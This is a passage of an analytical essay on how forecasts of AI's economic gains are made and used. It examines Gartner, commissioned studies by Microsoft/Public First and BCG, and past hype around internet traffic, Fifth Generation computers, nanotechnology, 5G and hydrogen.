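Van Lente mostly had in mind people developing the technology they made promises about. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied companies whose business is making predictions. They call these companies promissory organisations, meaning intermediaries that routinely produce claims about the future and help shape the markets they describe. Their main example is Gartner, an American firm that advises other companies on which information technology to buy. Its revenue in 2013 was $1.78 billion, six times that of its nearest rival.

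In one of their cases, an English council was choosing software for dealing with residents, and its staff liked a small supplier that none of them had heard of. They asked Gartner, whose analysts hadn't heard of the supplier either, and one analyst wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for its kind of product. Another analyst then met the supplier, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into Gartner's ignorance. The council dropped the supplier soon afterwards.

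Gartner's categories clearly harmed the supplier, but they may not have decided the outcome. Some of the council's staff were already sceptical and gathering support against the supplier, so they may have used Gartner's letter mainly to strengthen their case. Similarly, a minister who quotes a growth forecast in support of a plan may have favoured the plan before seeing the forecast.

Gartner's best-known product is the Magic Quadrant, a square chart that ranks the sellers of one type of software. The chart is hard to read when it shows too many sellers, so Gartner prefers to include between 10 and 25. When the chart for social software became too crowded, Gartner split the market into three and drew a chart for each, according to *Who's really shaping the digital future?* (Pollock, 2016). Companies then had to compete in markets that Gartner had separated partly to keep its chart readable.

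Buyers know that the chart is a simplification. *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* (Pollock 2012) found that Gartner's clients were wary of its rankings and suspected that its analysts were too close to the sellers, but still used the rankings. This can be reasonable, because buyers want a supplier that will still exist in ten years, and one that Gartner ranks badly may lose its other customers even if the ranking is unfair. Buyers therefore consult Gartner because other buyers do. Christopher May, who reviewed Pollock and Williams's 2016 book for the LSE, recalled that people at his university mentioned "Gartner's" suggestions so often that he thought Gartner was a colleague.

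A finance minister may think PwC's $15.7 trillion growth forecast is fanciful, but journalists and opposition politicians will quote it at her, and foreign governments may plan around it.

A mistake in a ranking causes more trouble than a mistake in a growth forecast. A seller that does badly in a Magic Quadrant has good reason to attack it, and a manager at one software company boasted of having disproved every sentence of an analyst's comments. Partly for this reason, Gartner puts its rankings through several rounds of internal review. It treats looser predictions, which Pollock and Williams call "visions let loose", differently. Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst review his old forecasts in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Ten years after the prediction,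 few in the audience thought it had come true. They laughed, he joked about another of his failures, and nobody seemed to think less of him.

Most growth forecasts resemble the distance-learning prediction more than the chart. They rarely name a loser who would want to check them, and they look so far ahead that their publishers may have moved on before the forecast year arrives. PwC's figure will be hard to check even in 2030, because nobody will be able to observe its baseline. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took a bigger risk by forecasting actual growth.

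Pollock and Williams have since argued in their book *After Hype* that hype has become an organised business and is no longer just noise around innovation.

### What the publishers gain

Forecasts of new technology are often too high, but not necessarily because the forecasters know too little. Pollock and Williams quote the scholars Frank Geels and Wim Smit, who think promoters set their first promises high to attract sponsors and get onto the political agenda.

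Consultancies such as PwC and McKinsey advise companies on using AI, so a large forecast also helps advertise their services. The Boston Consulting Group's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* gives three scenarios for Britain, which add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to GDP over ten years. In the lowest, businesses use only off-the-shelf AI. The other £600 billion depends on "deep" adoption, in which companies in the more exposed industries tailor AI to their work and build it into their systems, which companies often hire consultants to do. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington make a more general complaint in *The Big Con*, arguing that consultants sell an "impression of value" and little else (Fortune, 2026).

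Gartner's analysts also look down on consultants. One told Williams and Pollock (2015), in *Industry Analysts*, that consultancies can't give independent advice because they have so many staff to keep busy. He had an interest in saying so, as Gartner sells its independence. Another analyst described the big consultancies as clients that get most of the research they need from Gartner. If so, a company that checks a Gartner prediction against its consultants' advice may be checking it against Gartner's own research.

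Beckert (2021), a study of how organisations imagine the future, points out that firms use these visions to influence investors, consumers, regulators, courts and employees. A forecast of large economic gains can lead investors to expect an enormous market, which helps a company that has to spend billions on computers before it makes a profit. It also gives regulators an idea of what a strict rule might cost. Anthropic's scenarios don't read much like sales material, since the one with the largest gain also has unemployment of 11.9%, though even an alarming scenario implies that the product is powerful.

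Ministries need growth because it funds their spending. Suppose a treasury collects 35% of GDP in tax and assumes that AI will add half a percentage point to growth every year for ten years. By the end, the economy will be about 5% larger than it would have been without AI, and the extra tax will come to 1.8% of GDP. In an economy of £3 trillion, that is £54 billion a year that the government doesn't have to find by raising tax rates or cutting services. Officials choosing between two respectable forecasts know that the higher one makes the budget easier.

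### Microsoft's £550 billion

*Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* is a typical commissioned study. Public First, a British consultancy, carried it out for Microsoft, as the summary states. The study's headline claim is that AI and cloud computing could raise British GDP by more than £550 billion by 2035. Public First equates this with an extra 2% of growth a year, more than the 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs' economists once expected for the United States.

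To get the figure, Public First had GPT-4, a language model, judge how likely AI was to save workers a significant amount of time on each of more than 17,000 combinations of tasks and occupations, then added up the results for each occupation. The method came from an academic paper and is not obviously biased. But OpenAI developed GPT-4, and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, so Microsoft's consultants were using a product made by Microsoft's business partner to estimate how useful such products would be.

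The study recommends faster planning decisions and energy connections for data centres, and more training in digital skills. This advice suits its sponsor, Microsoft, which was then spending £2.5 billion over three years to more than double its data centres in Britain and had promised to train a million people. Microsoft's interest does not make the advice wrong. Britain had only 1.3% of the world's computing capacity in 2022, and companies that wanted to build data centres did face delays.

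The summary's choice of obstacles is harder to defend. It lists three things that hold Britain back: poor infrastructure, businesses that don't know what AI could do for them, and a lack of skills. Public First also asked businesses about specific barriers to using AI, and more than 70% considered the quality of its output, its unreliability and its lack of transparency important. Microsoft would have to fix these faults in the product, but they appear only in the body of the study, followed by an assurance that such concerns will probably fade.

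Public First also estimated that if AI took five years longer to roll out fully, the gain in 2035 would be more than £150 billion smaller. This supports its claim that the next five years are crucial. But much of the £150 billion would only be delayed, because a country that finished the rollout in 2040 would still get the full gain from then on. Britain would lose more than that only if other countries took something in the meantime that it couldn't get back, and Public First didn't estimate that loss.

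The £550 billion changes as it moves towards the front of the document:

| Part of the study | Where the gain comes from | What qualifies the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | AI | "Significant uncertainty", a "plausible central estimate", and "the right enablers in place" |
| Introduction | Cloud computing and AI | "Could" |
| Summary | "Digital technologies such as AI and cloud" | "Could" |

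The methods section describes the number differently again, as the opportunity from generative AI, which produces text and images. The summary mentions the enablers as things Britain should invest in, but no longer as a condition on the number. These differences were all in the study before any journalist read it.

### Reports that cite other reports

Figures also change when one publisher borrows from another. In *Easy to read, easier to write*, Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga (2025) used bibliometric methods to review what recent consultancy reports on AI in business, policymaking and strategic management cited as evidence. They found that many people use these reports, and with good reason, because consultants write quickly, focus on their clients' problems and make their work easy to obtain. But the evidence was often unsatisfactory. Consultancies cited one another's reports, relied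 on surveys without explaining how they were conducted, and gave poor references or none.

Suppose one consultancy surveys 300 executives and reports that AI saves them a day a week. A second cites the first, and a third cites both. A civil servant who finds the figure in all three reports will think it well established, although it rests on a single survey whose questions she can't see. Mackenzie and colleagues studied reports about using AI, a broader group than growth forecasts. A badly referenced number can still be correct, but the reader can't check whether it is.

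BCG's note is far better documented than that, though outsiders can't check all of it. Its estimates of how much AI helps workers draw on more than 175 sources, including BCG's own cases and publications and academic research. BCG explains each step, so a reader can trace a number from the original experiments to the headline and see what is lost in between.

The experiments measure how much more workers get done with AI. For common tasks such as email, scheduling and simple writing, BCG found estimates from 2.5% to 45.9%, and it used 15% for industries without good evidence of their own. Where a single study gave a range, BCG used the upper limit, which left that study's uncertainty out of the calculation.

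BCG then converted the gain on each task into a gain for the economy, using Acemoglu's factor of 0.57. It counted a 15% gain in a worker's output as a 15% rise in total factor productivity, then divided by 0.57 to get a 26% rise in labour productivity. Acemoglu had multiplied by 0.57 first, which lowered his estimate. Had BCG done the same, the two steps would have cancelled out, leaving a 15% rise and a range for the British economy of about £230 billion to £570 billion. BCG defends its method as consistent with the work of economists at the OECD and Goldman Sachs. If it is, the three use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

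Acemoglu's reduction for harder tasks got lost too, although BCG does describe its result as what Britain could gain if workers matched the experiments.

The last caveats in BCG's note are the easiest to drop when people repeat its figure. BCG states that its model "is not a GDP forecast", and that the £1 trillion is the top of a range and a ten-year total. Public First's £550 billion is the gain in 2035 alone. BCG says that counting the full gain in every year would roughly double the ten-year total, so £1 trillion implies a full gain of about £200 billion a year. BCG's highest scenario is therefore much less optimistic than Public First's central estimate, although readers who see only the two headline figures are likely to assume the opposite.

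### Low figures and wary readers

A publisher's interests are a poor guide to the size of its forecast. BCG points out that its figures for Britain are lower than those of the OECD, which doesn't sell AI or advice on adopting it. BCG also assumed that AI would not improve, and counted no gains from deep adoption in industries where it had no evidence of a benefit. The highest estimate in most comparisons comes from Epoch AI, a research group. Goldman Sachs, which could profit from an investment boom, and PwC have published low figures as well as high ones.

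A forecast is not necessarily wrong because its publisher has a stake in the answer. Microsoft probably knows more about how companies use AI than most university economists do, and it pays for studies partly because it expects them to support what it already believes. Experts without such a stake have biases too, and an economist who predicts very small gains may get as much attention as one who predicts explosive growth.

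Williams and Pollock cite research finding that financial analysts, who predict companies' earnings, tend to overestimate growth and underestimate risk. Researchers have blamed the analysts' habit of copying one another, their own financial interests, and employers who promote optimists. Economists who forecast GDP at the same banks as these analysts have different incentives, so the findings may not apply to them.

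Readers also adjust for what they know about a publisher. Pollock called Gartner's clients "sophisticated and wary consumers", and a treasury economist who reads a consultancy's forecast is probably at least as wary. If consultants' figures usually turn out twice too high, she can halve them. But halving BCG's £1 trillion and Public First's £550 billion still leaves BCG looking more optimistic, because halving doesn't correct a mistake about what the figures measure. And like the soil scientist, a wary reader may still have to act on a forecast she has discounted once someone else has written it into the rules.

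## Earlier technologies: forecasts that steered money and governments

Most forecasts of AI's economic gains are about years that haven't arrived, so nobody can check them yet. People made similar forecasts about older technologies, and most of those target dates have passed. Five of these forecasts are well known because companies or governments spent money or changed rules after hearing them. Those companies and governments might have done the same without the forecasts, because they were also watching their rivals and could see the technology improving.

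### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce stated in its report The Emerging Digital Economy that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that multiplies traffic more than twelvefold in a year. The statement described current growth, but people treated it as a forecast because companies laying cables had to guess how much traffic the cables would carry for years afterwards.

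Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, wrote several papers correcting the figure. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, he traced it from the department to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, and from there to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest carriers of Internet traffic. In a follow-up message, *Re* (2010), he explained that O'Dell and UUNET's chairman had mostly been talking about capacity, and only about UUNET's own, whereas the government had presented the figure as growth in Internet use overall.

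The number spread quickly. *Internet Info for Real People*, a local newspaper column (Curt, 1998), described quotations from the report circulating in the media within a month. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), repeated a similar rate in a book. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that America's supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand in the next few years.

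Internet traffic did double about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996. According to Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, it then went back to roughly doubling every year, as it had in the early 1990s. The main long-distance links in the United States carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. If traffic had doubled every 100 days for the next three years, they would have carried between 5 and 8 million terabytes a month. In December 2000, they carried 20,000 to 35,000.

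Public information was enough to show that something was wrong. Odlyzko calculated that if internet traffic had doubled every three months since the end of 1994, each of half a billion users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

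TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that companies laying fibre spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere. He thought the myth that the Internet was growing sixteenfold a year had surely helped inflate the bubble in optical networking shares, and had perhaps fed the wider rush into Internet companies. At that rate of growth, he wrote, "the first mover may have an unbeatable advantage", and no price would be too high for getting in early. The false figure therefore raised both the gain investors expected and the share of it they thought would go to the leader.

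Odlyzko didn't measure how much of the $200 billion the myth accounted for, and other factors contributed. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened American telephone markets to new companies, which wanted their own networks. Engineers were also learning to send many signals down one fibre in different colours of light, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. Rivalry would have caused overbuilding even with an accurate forecast, because ten carriers that each build for a fifth of next year's traffic together build twice the capacity needed.

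The glut also helps test whether building for a forecast can make it come true. Odlyzko had monthly figures for the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. At the end of 1998 the link was badly congested, and SWITCH tripled its capacity. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth. Between 1996 and early 2001, capacity grew by 165% a year and traffic by 88%. One academic network can't represent the whole Internet, and Odlyzko accepted that more capacity encourages new uses over time, but the added capacity did not lead these users to send sixteen times as much data.

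### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear its plans for a new kind of computer. The project started the following year and had ten years to produce machines that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The ministry called them the Fifth Generation because they would follow computers built from valves, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale chips. The ministry forecast what computers would be able to do and gave no figure for GDP, but it expected the new machines to be central to the economy of the 1990s.

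Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the forecast to American readers in a 1983 book. They warned that the country that led in this kind of computing would gain an enormous economic advantage, and that Japan could well be that country. Feigenbaum knew the subject as well as anyone, but he had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The warning was easy to believe because Japanese companies had just taken most of the market for a new type of memory chip.

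Other governments reacted to Japan's Fifth Generation project before the Japanese had built anything. Britain began the Alvey programme in 1983, with £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. The European Community started ESPRIT in 1984 and, together with European companies, put up about 1.5 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for the first phase. American computer companies set up a joint research company in Texas, and in 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risk of such collaborations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion in ten years on faster computers, a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. Together, these responses cost several times the roughly $400 million that Japan's government spent on its project.

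The Japanese researchers built machines that ran logic programs on many processors at once, but not computers that could hold a conversation or translate well. Ordinary computers improved so fast that specialised machines soon had little advantage, and when the project ended the ministry offered its software to anyone who wanted it. Strategic Computing's vehicle and assistant also fell short, and by the late 1980s DARPA had moved much of the money from AI to parallel computing.

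Western governments acted mainly out of rivalry, and the possibility that Japan's plan would succeed was enough to make them respond. But the rivalry probably affected the size and timing of their programmes more than their direction. DARPA's computer scientists already wanted a larger programme, and ESPRIT's planners worried about IBM as much as about Japan. Japan's project gave both groups an argument that politicians understood.

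The Fifth Generation race was also fairly harmless. Governments mostly paid for more research at the usual pace and relaxed only antitrust rules. The Fifth Generation is therefore a weaker example of race dynamics than its reputation suggests.

### Nanotechnology's trillion dollars

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at scales of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. In 2001 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation published a forecast that worldwide sales of products in which nanotechnology played a key role would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. The total was the sum of separate industry estimates, including $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics and $180 billion for medicines.

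Politicians and research ministries repeated the figure for years, usually without the words "in which nanotechnology played a key role". Lux Research, a consultancy, soon published a larger forecast of $2.6 trillion by 2014. In 2003, Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years, and annual federal spending rose from under $500 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. Dozens of other countries started their own programmes.

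The forecast can't have caused the American programme, though, because President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, before the forecast was published. Roco was one of the initiative's main architects, so the $1 trillion figure came from someone already running the programme it justified. The forecast may have helped the budget grow and persuaded other countries to join in. Comparisons of national spending probably did as much, because they showed Japan and Western Europe each spending about as much as the United States.

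Lux Research estimated that companies sold $1.6 trillion of "nano-enabled" products in 2014, which would mean the forecast came true early. But that method counts the whole price of anything that contains nanotechnology, so a $30,000 car with $50 of scratch-resistant nano-coating adds $30,000 to the total. Such a loose definition would have made the forecast easy to meet. Electronics, for example, could reach its $300 billion with little help from the initiative, because chipmakers following Moore's law were already about to shrink the parts of a transistor below 100 billionths of a metre.

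Technical progress therefore explains most of what the forecast got right. The initiative itself began because its founders had persuaded the White House before the forecast existed. A sceptic who looked only at the sales figures would conclude that the forecast had been remarkably accurate.

### The race to 5G

Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks carry more data than 4G and respond faster. In January 2017, before any country had a commercial 5G network, the chipmaker Qualcomm published a study it had commissioned from the research firm IHS Markit and others. According to Qualcomm's *Landmark Study on Impact of 5G Mobile Technology Released* (2017), 5G could enable up to $12.3 trillion of goods and services in 2035 and support up to 22 million jobs.

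The same press release put 5G's cumulative contribution to world GDP from 2020 to 2035 at $3 trillion. Even if all of it arrived in 2035, it would be a quarter of the headline sales figure. Both numbers can be right because adding up sales counts the same value more than once. If a farmer sells wheat for $1 to a miller, who sells the flour for $2 to a baker, who sells a loaf for $4, the sales add up to $7 but GDP rises by $4. Sales also include things people would have bought in some other form without 5G.

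Mobile operators need radio frequencies, known as spectrum, and governments decide who gets them. IP Carrier (2025), a telecoms blog, points out that every generation of network since 3G has come with growth claims, partly because governments have to be convinced to release more spectrum.

In the United States, the most widely repeated forecast came from a different study, by the consultancy Accenture. It estimated in 2017 that mobile operators would invest about $275 billion in 5G, which "could create up to 3 million jobs and boost GDP by $500 billion". CTIA, the American mobile industry's trade association, sent the study to the regulators. In April 2018 it added a ranking of ten countries. Analysys Mason's *China holds narrow lead in global race to 5G* (2018) reported that China came first, ahead of South Korea and the United States. Bicheno (2018), in *CTIA uses China 5G lead to goad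 Trump into concessions*, quoted the association's president, Meredith Attwell Baker, warning that America would "not get a second chance".

Journalists combined the two studies. Axios' *China is winning the 5G race* (2018) gave $500 billion and 3 million jobs as the advantage for the first country to deploy 5G. Accenture had estimated what the investment would produce regardless of which country finished first. The article treated the whole gain as depending on the race, although no economist had calculated what finishing first was worth.

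Baker's own history of the industry gave her listeners a reason to doubt that the gains from winning would last. She credited Europe with winning 2G, Japan with leading in 3G and the United States with 4G, so by her account a lead in one generation had not guaranteed a lead in the next.

Five months after the ranking came out, the FCC limited local governments' power over small 5G antennas. It capped their fees at roughly their costs and gave them 60 days to rule on an antenna that used an existing structure and 90 days on one that needed a new structure. The order, FCC's *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018), promised to help ensure that the country "wins the global race to 5G". Its second paragraph cited the $275 billion, the 3 million jobs and the half trillion dollars, with footnotes to studies that CTIA had filed. The order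 also cited a newer study, Accenture (2018), also commissioned by CTIA, which modelled the effect of relaxing the kind of local rules that the order relaxed and estimated that building 5G a year sooner would be worth another $100 billion.

The commission clearly used the forecast, but its order also contains evidence that the forecast did not influence the decision much. Operators planned to invest the $275 billion before the commission acted, so most of the half trillion would have come anyway, and only the $100 billion was relevant to the decision. The commission also had an estimate from the glassmaker Corning that its rules would save $2 billion in costs and lead to about $2.4 billion of extra building, which is less than 1% of the investment already planned. The commissioners had other reasons to act too, since federal courts disagreed about what the law let cities charge, and local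 officials in several states had written to ask for a national rule.

The race still affected the argument. Other cities and the League of California Cities wanted a different approach, and the commissioners were weighing cities' control over streets and fees against a national contest with China. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the worry that people will use an AI race to get rid of rules. But antenna permits matter much less than safety tests, and the commission still allowed reasonable rules about appearance.

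The White House repeated the figures twice in 2019. *President Donald J. Trump Is Taking Action to Ensure that America Wins* (2019) attributed them to "a recent study" and dropped the words "up to" from the gains. Seven weeks later, *Ensuring America Reaches Its 5G Potential* (2019) credited "a leading industry association".

Qualcomm's original country figures projected that China would have $984 billion of the 5G industry's revenue in 2035, compared with $719 billion for the United States. IHS Markit's *The 5G Economy in a Post-COVID-19 Era* (2020) raised China's figure to $1.5 trillion, mainly because China was investing more, and cut the rest of the world's by about 19%. Anyone in Washington who took the new figure as a sign that America should spend more would have been reacting indirectly to Chinese spending.

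Operators built the networks, but their own gains have been small so far. The newspaper BusinessDay reports that researchers at GSMA, the mobile operators' international trade body, found revenue growth modest and largely flat since 5G's launch. An analysis in Communications Today, written almost five years after the first commercial networks opened, concluded that 5G had not changed the trend in operators' revenue. Customers may still have gained, because faster phones at the same price benefit them without raising anyone's revenue. The $12.3 trillion forecast is for 2035, and checking it will require deciding which of that year's sales would not have happened on 4G.

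The industry has already moved on to forecasting the gains from 6G. Baburajan (2026), in *GSMA*, reports the trade body's estimate that 6G could add $1.24 trillion a year by 2040 and its warning that a spectrum shortage could cost the world $520 billion.

### Hydrogen and fuel cells

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity, and its only exhaust is water vapour. In *Imagining a hydrogen economy*, Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer (2025) count three waves of expectation that hydrogen would transform the energy system. In the 1970s, scientists imagined making hydrogen with nuclear power. From the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, the excitement was mostly about cars. The third wave, which began in the late 2010s and continues today, presents hydrogen as a way to store and move renewable energy.

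A forecast launch date drove the second hydrogen wave. *Investment in the infrastructure for hydrogen passenger cars* (Bento, 2015) reports that Daimler said it would sell hydrogen cars in 2004, and that Honda, Toyota and General Motors made strong statements of their own. Politicians picked up the theme. Bill Clinton promoted hydrogen as a clean fuel, George W. Bush called it the "freedom fuel", and Iceland announced it wanted to be the first hydrogen economy.

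Drivers won't buy hydrogen cars without places to refuel, and a fuel company won't spend $1 million or more on a filling station without cars to serve. Studies put the cost of a European network for 16 million cars at €60 billion. A confident forecast can help here, much as the chipmakers' shared timetable did. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities*, a 2015 study comparing hydrogen fuel-cell cars with hybrids, which run on ordinary petrol, finds that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology needs new infrastructure.

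Excitement about hydrogen did spur companies to act. Bakker and Budde (2012) conclude in *Technological hype and disappointment* that it set off two races, one to innovate and one to make promises. They also argue that hype can end a waiting game. The hydrogen forecast therefore partly caused the rivalry, as people suspect is happening with AI.

Bakker (2010), in *The car industry and the blow-out of the hydrogen hype*, compared carmakers' prototypes with their statements about market release. He found that the carmakers had inflated the hype and had switched between very optimistic and more modest statements, possibly to suit their interests. Optimism attracted sponsors. But if governments in California and Europe believed that clean cars were ready, they might require companies to sell them, and Bento suggests that the modest statements could have helped to temper governments' enthusiasm.

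The cars did not arrive in 2004. Manufacturers blamed technical problems, the cost of fuel cells and the lack of filling stations, and Toyota did not put its first hydrogen car on general sale until the end of 2014. Interest in fuel cells for buildings and power stations rose and fell in a similar way. In 2001 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German daily, ran 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Press attention then fell sharply.

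But work on fuel cells for buildings continued much as before. Researchers kept up their conference series, and European governments increased their commitments after the peak. Journalists and companies had lowered their expectations of fuel cells, but they still thought the world needed cleaner energy. And as van Lente's cycle of promises and requirements predicts, the promises of the boom years had turned into programmes with budgets and staff.

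Bento's sales figures also show that the industry kept growing long after the excitement had passed. Companies shipped a few hundred fuel cells in 2001 and an estimated 66,000 in 2013. Customers were buying them for uses that had not been the main attraction in 2001. Much of the growth came from Japan, where the government had subsidised more than 40,000 units that heat and power homes. In the United States, owners of forklift trucks bought fuel cells, some of them without subsidies.

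Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, report that after the disappointment researchers found private money in particular hard to get, and that members of the hydrogen community felt earlier promises were now hurting them. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that organisations differed in how strongly they reacted to the rise and fall of the hype. Bakker and Budde's 2012 study concludes that disappointment did most damage where nobody had turned the high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. If AI follows this pattern, a fall in enthusiasm would hurt start-ups that depend on the next round of investment much more than it would hurt government programmes already under way.

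### Gartner's hype cycle

People often describe histories like hydrogen's with a chart that Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology over time in five stages. A breakthrough sets off publicity, and expectations climb to a peak. They then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail, recover as the surviving companies work out what the technology is good for, and level off when ordinary customers adopt it.

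Gartner's hype cycle chart is comforting for anyone who invested near the peak, because it shows a recovery after the fall. Consultants can use it to advise clients on timing. Both uses are risky unless most technologies follow the curve, and the evidence is against that. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and found results that did not fit it. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes an analyst who went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He came to believe that the typical technology does not follow the cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the ones that were overhyped and then succeeded.

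The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and gloom to widespread use, while many others spread without those swings. Of those that fall into a slump, about six in ten never recover. An investor who holds on through a slump because they expect the recovery shown on the chart would therefore be wrong more often than right.

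van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, explain some of the variety by comparing Internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. The shapes differed a good deal, and a field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels fitted together. People might lose faith in a particular gene therapy, for example, and still believe that medicine will one day repair genes. Hydrogen doesn't fit the chart either, because it has had three peaks in fifty years.

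Users of Gartner's curve also disagree at times about what its vertical axis measures. Researchers often count newspaper articles because that is easy to do. But in the fuel-cell case, press coverage and engineering work moved separately, so a fall in the curve would have been a poor guide to what engineers were doing. Anyone who says that AI is at the peak or in the trough should specify whether they mean press coverage or engineering work.

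### Which forecasts changed decisions

The forecasts that moved the most money in these cases were ones that a manager could turn directly into a decision. A carrier that believes traffic doubles every 100 days can work out how much fibre to lay next year. A fuel company that believes in a 2004 launch date can work out when to build filling stations. Nobody can work out how much to build, or when, from a $1 trillion market for nanotechnology or $12.3 trillion of sales in 2035. Such totals appeared mostly in speeches, budgets and regulatory documents, often after a decision had been made or in support of one that officials already favoured.

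AI's growth forecasts are mostly totals of this second kind. By analogy, a forecast of how much computing AI companies will need, or of when AI will do a certain job, probably steers investment more than PwC's $15.7 trillion total does. This is an inference from a few examples, and a total could still matter by making a whole field seem respectable.

Governments reacted more to reports about a rival than to predicted gains. Japan's plan and the 5G ranking both named a competitor and implied that it was ahead. The Japanese plan included no growth figure but still prompted programmes in the United States, Britain and the European Community. If the pattern holds for AI, a minister is more likely to act on a chart showing China six months behind the United States than on an estimate that AI will add 1.5 points to growth, though the estimate helps her explain the cost.

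Accuracy made surprisingly little difference to a forecast's influence. The claim about Internet traffic was more than 200 times too high within three years, yet it accompanied the largest waste of money of the five cases. The claim could have been corrected all along, but the carriers mostly kept their traffic figures private, and the people who repeated it, such as Crowe, had networks or shares to sell.

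All five cases are famous because something happened after the forecast. Historians have no reason to remember the forecasts that led to nothing, so these cases can show how a forecast steers people but not how often it does.

### What is different about AI

Hydrogen cars had no customers in 2001, and the Fifth Generation computer did not exist in 1982. AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users and tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. Investors can watch sales rise each quarter, and managers can try a product before believing a forecast about it, so investment depends less on growth forecasts. The influence of those forecasts is also harder to detect, because a company that builds data centres could be responding to existing orders.

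Companies with real customers can still overbuild. The Internet carriers had real customers, and their traffic was doubling every year, faster than any other communications service had ever grown, but they built for much faster growth. Suppose demand for AI doubles every year while companies build for demand that quadruples. After three years, they would have capacity for 64 times the original demand but customers would want only 8 times, leaving seven-eighths of the capacity idle. Revenue would still have grown eightfold, so the business would have looked very successful.

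An AI glut might also leave behind less of lasting use. Fibre laid in the 1990s stayed in the ground, and later companies could buy capacity on it cheaply. But computer chips lose most of their value within several years, as better ones replace them.

AI forecasts may, however, have a better chance of fulfilling themselves than the traffic forecast did. A wider cable to Switzerland carried the same emails and web pages slightly faster, but researchers can use computers to train better AI models and run experiments, as well as to serve customers. If companies buy more chips than today's customers need, the spare ones can go into research, and the improved models may attract more customers. How much demand the extra chips can create depends on whether more computing keeps producing better models and whether businesses can use them.

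The rivalry over AI also differs from earlier ones. In the 1980s few people thought that whoever built the Fifth Generation computer would dominate the world. People who believe this about AI see more at stake in a rival's progress than there ever was in Analysys Mason's 5G ranking, and they would still believe it if every growth forecast were withdrawn.

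## Whether AI growth forecasts move governments

Ministers often quote forecasts of AI's economic gains in their speeches, but this does not show that the forecasts changed what any minister did. Three tests help to tell whether a forecast influenced a minister or was only quoted.

The timing test is whether a forecast reached the decision-maker before the decision. A forecast published afterward almost certainly didn't influence the decision, although officials sometimes see a consultancy's numbers before the public does. If a forecast arrived earlier, that is much weaker evidence that it had influence, because many other things also happened before the decision.

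A forecast passes the decision test if a different number would have changed a specific choice. Suppose a highways department builds a bypass if it expects more than 15,000 cars a day, and not otherwise. Anyone can change the traffic forecast in its appraisal from 16,000 to 14,000 and see that the recommendation changes.

Whether a forecast moved a government depends on what the government would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but comparisons help. For example, the same government may have acted differently while the forecast stayed the same, or another government may have acted the same way without a forecast.

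A minister's quotation of a forecast is, on its own, weak evidence that the forecast influenced him, because ministers also quote figures to support policies they have already chosen. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that influence is 50% likely. If she guesses that 90% of influenced ministers would quote the figure and 85% of the others would too, finding the quotation should raise her estimate only to 51%. Finding that the minister cut the budget after the forecaster halved the figure would be stronger evidence. If she would expect that from 40% of influenced ministers and 5% of the others, her estimate should rise to 89%.

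### Britain's £47 billion a year

Britain is a good place to apply the tests because its government published two large AI figures in January 2025 and set departments' budgets five months later.

Within weeks of Labour's victory in the July 2024 general election, its ministers asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a national plan for AI. ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption* shows that they were already using the IMF's estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year. The OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, adds that the gains depended on adoption and could be gradual.

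Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, made 50 recommendations. In the press release launching it, the UK government converted an IMF estimate into pounds, saying that if Britain fully embraced AI, the gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade.

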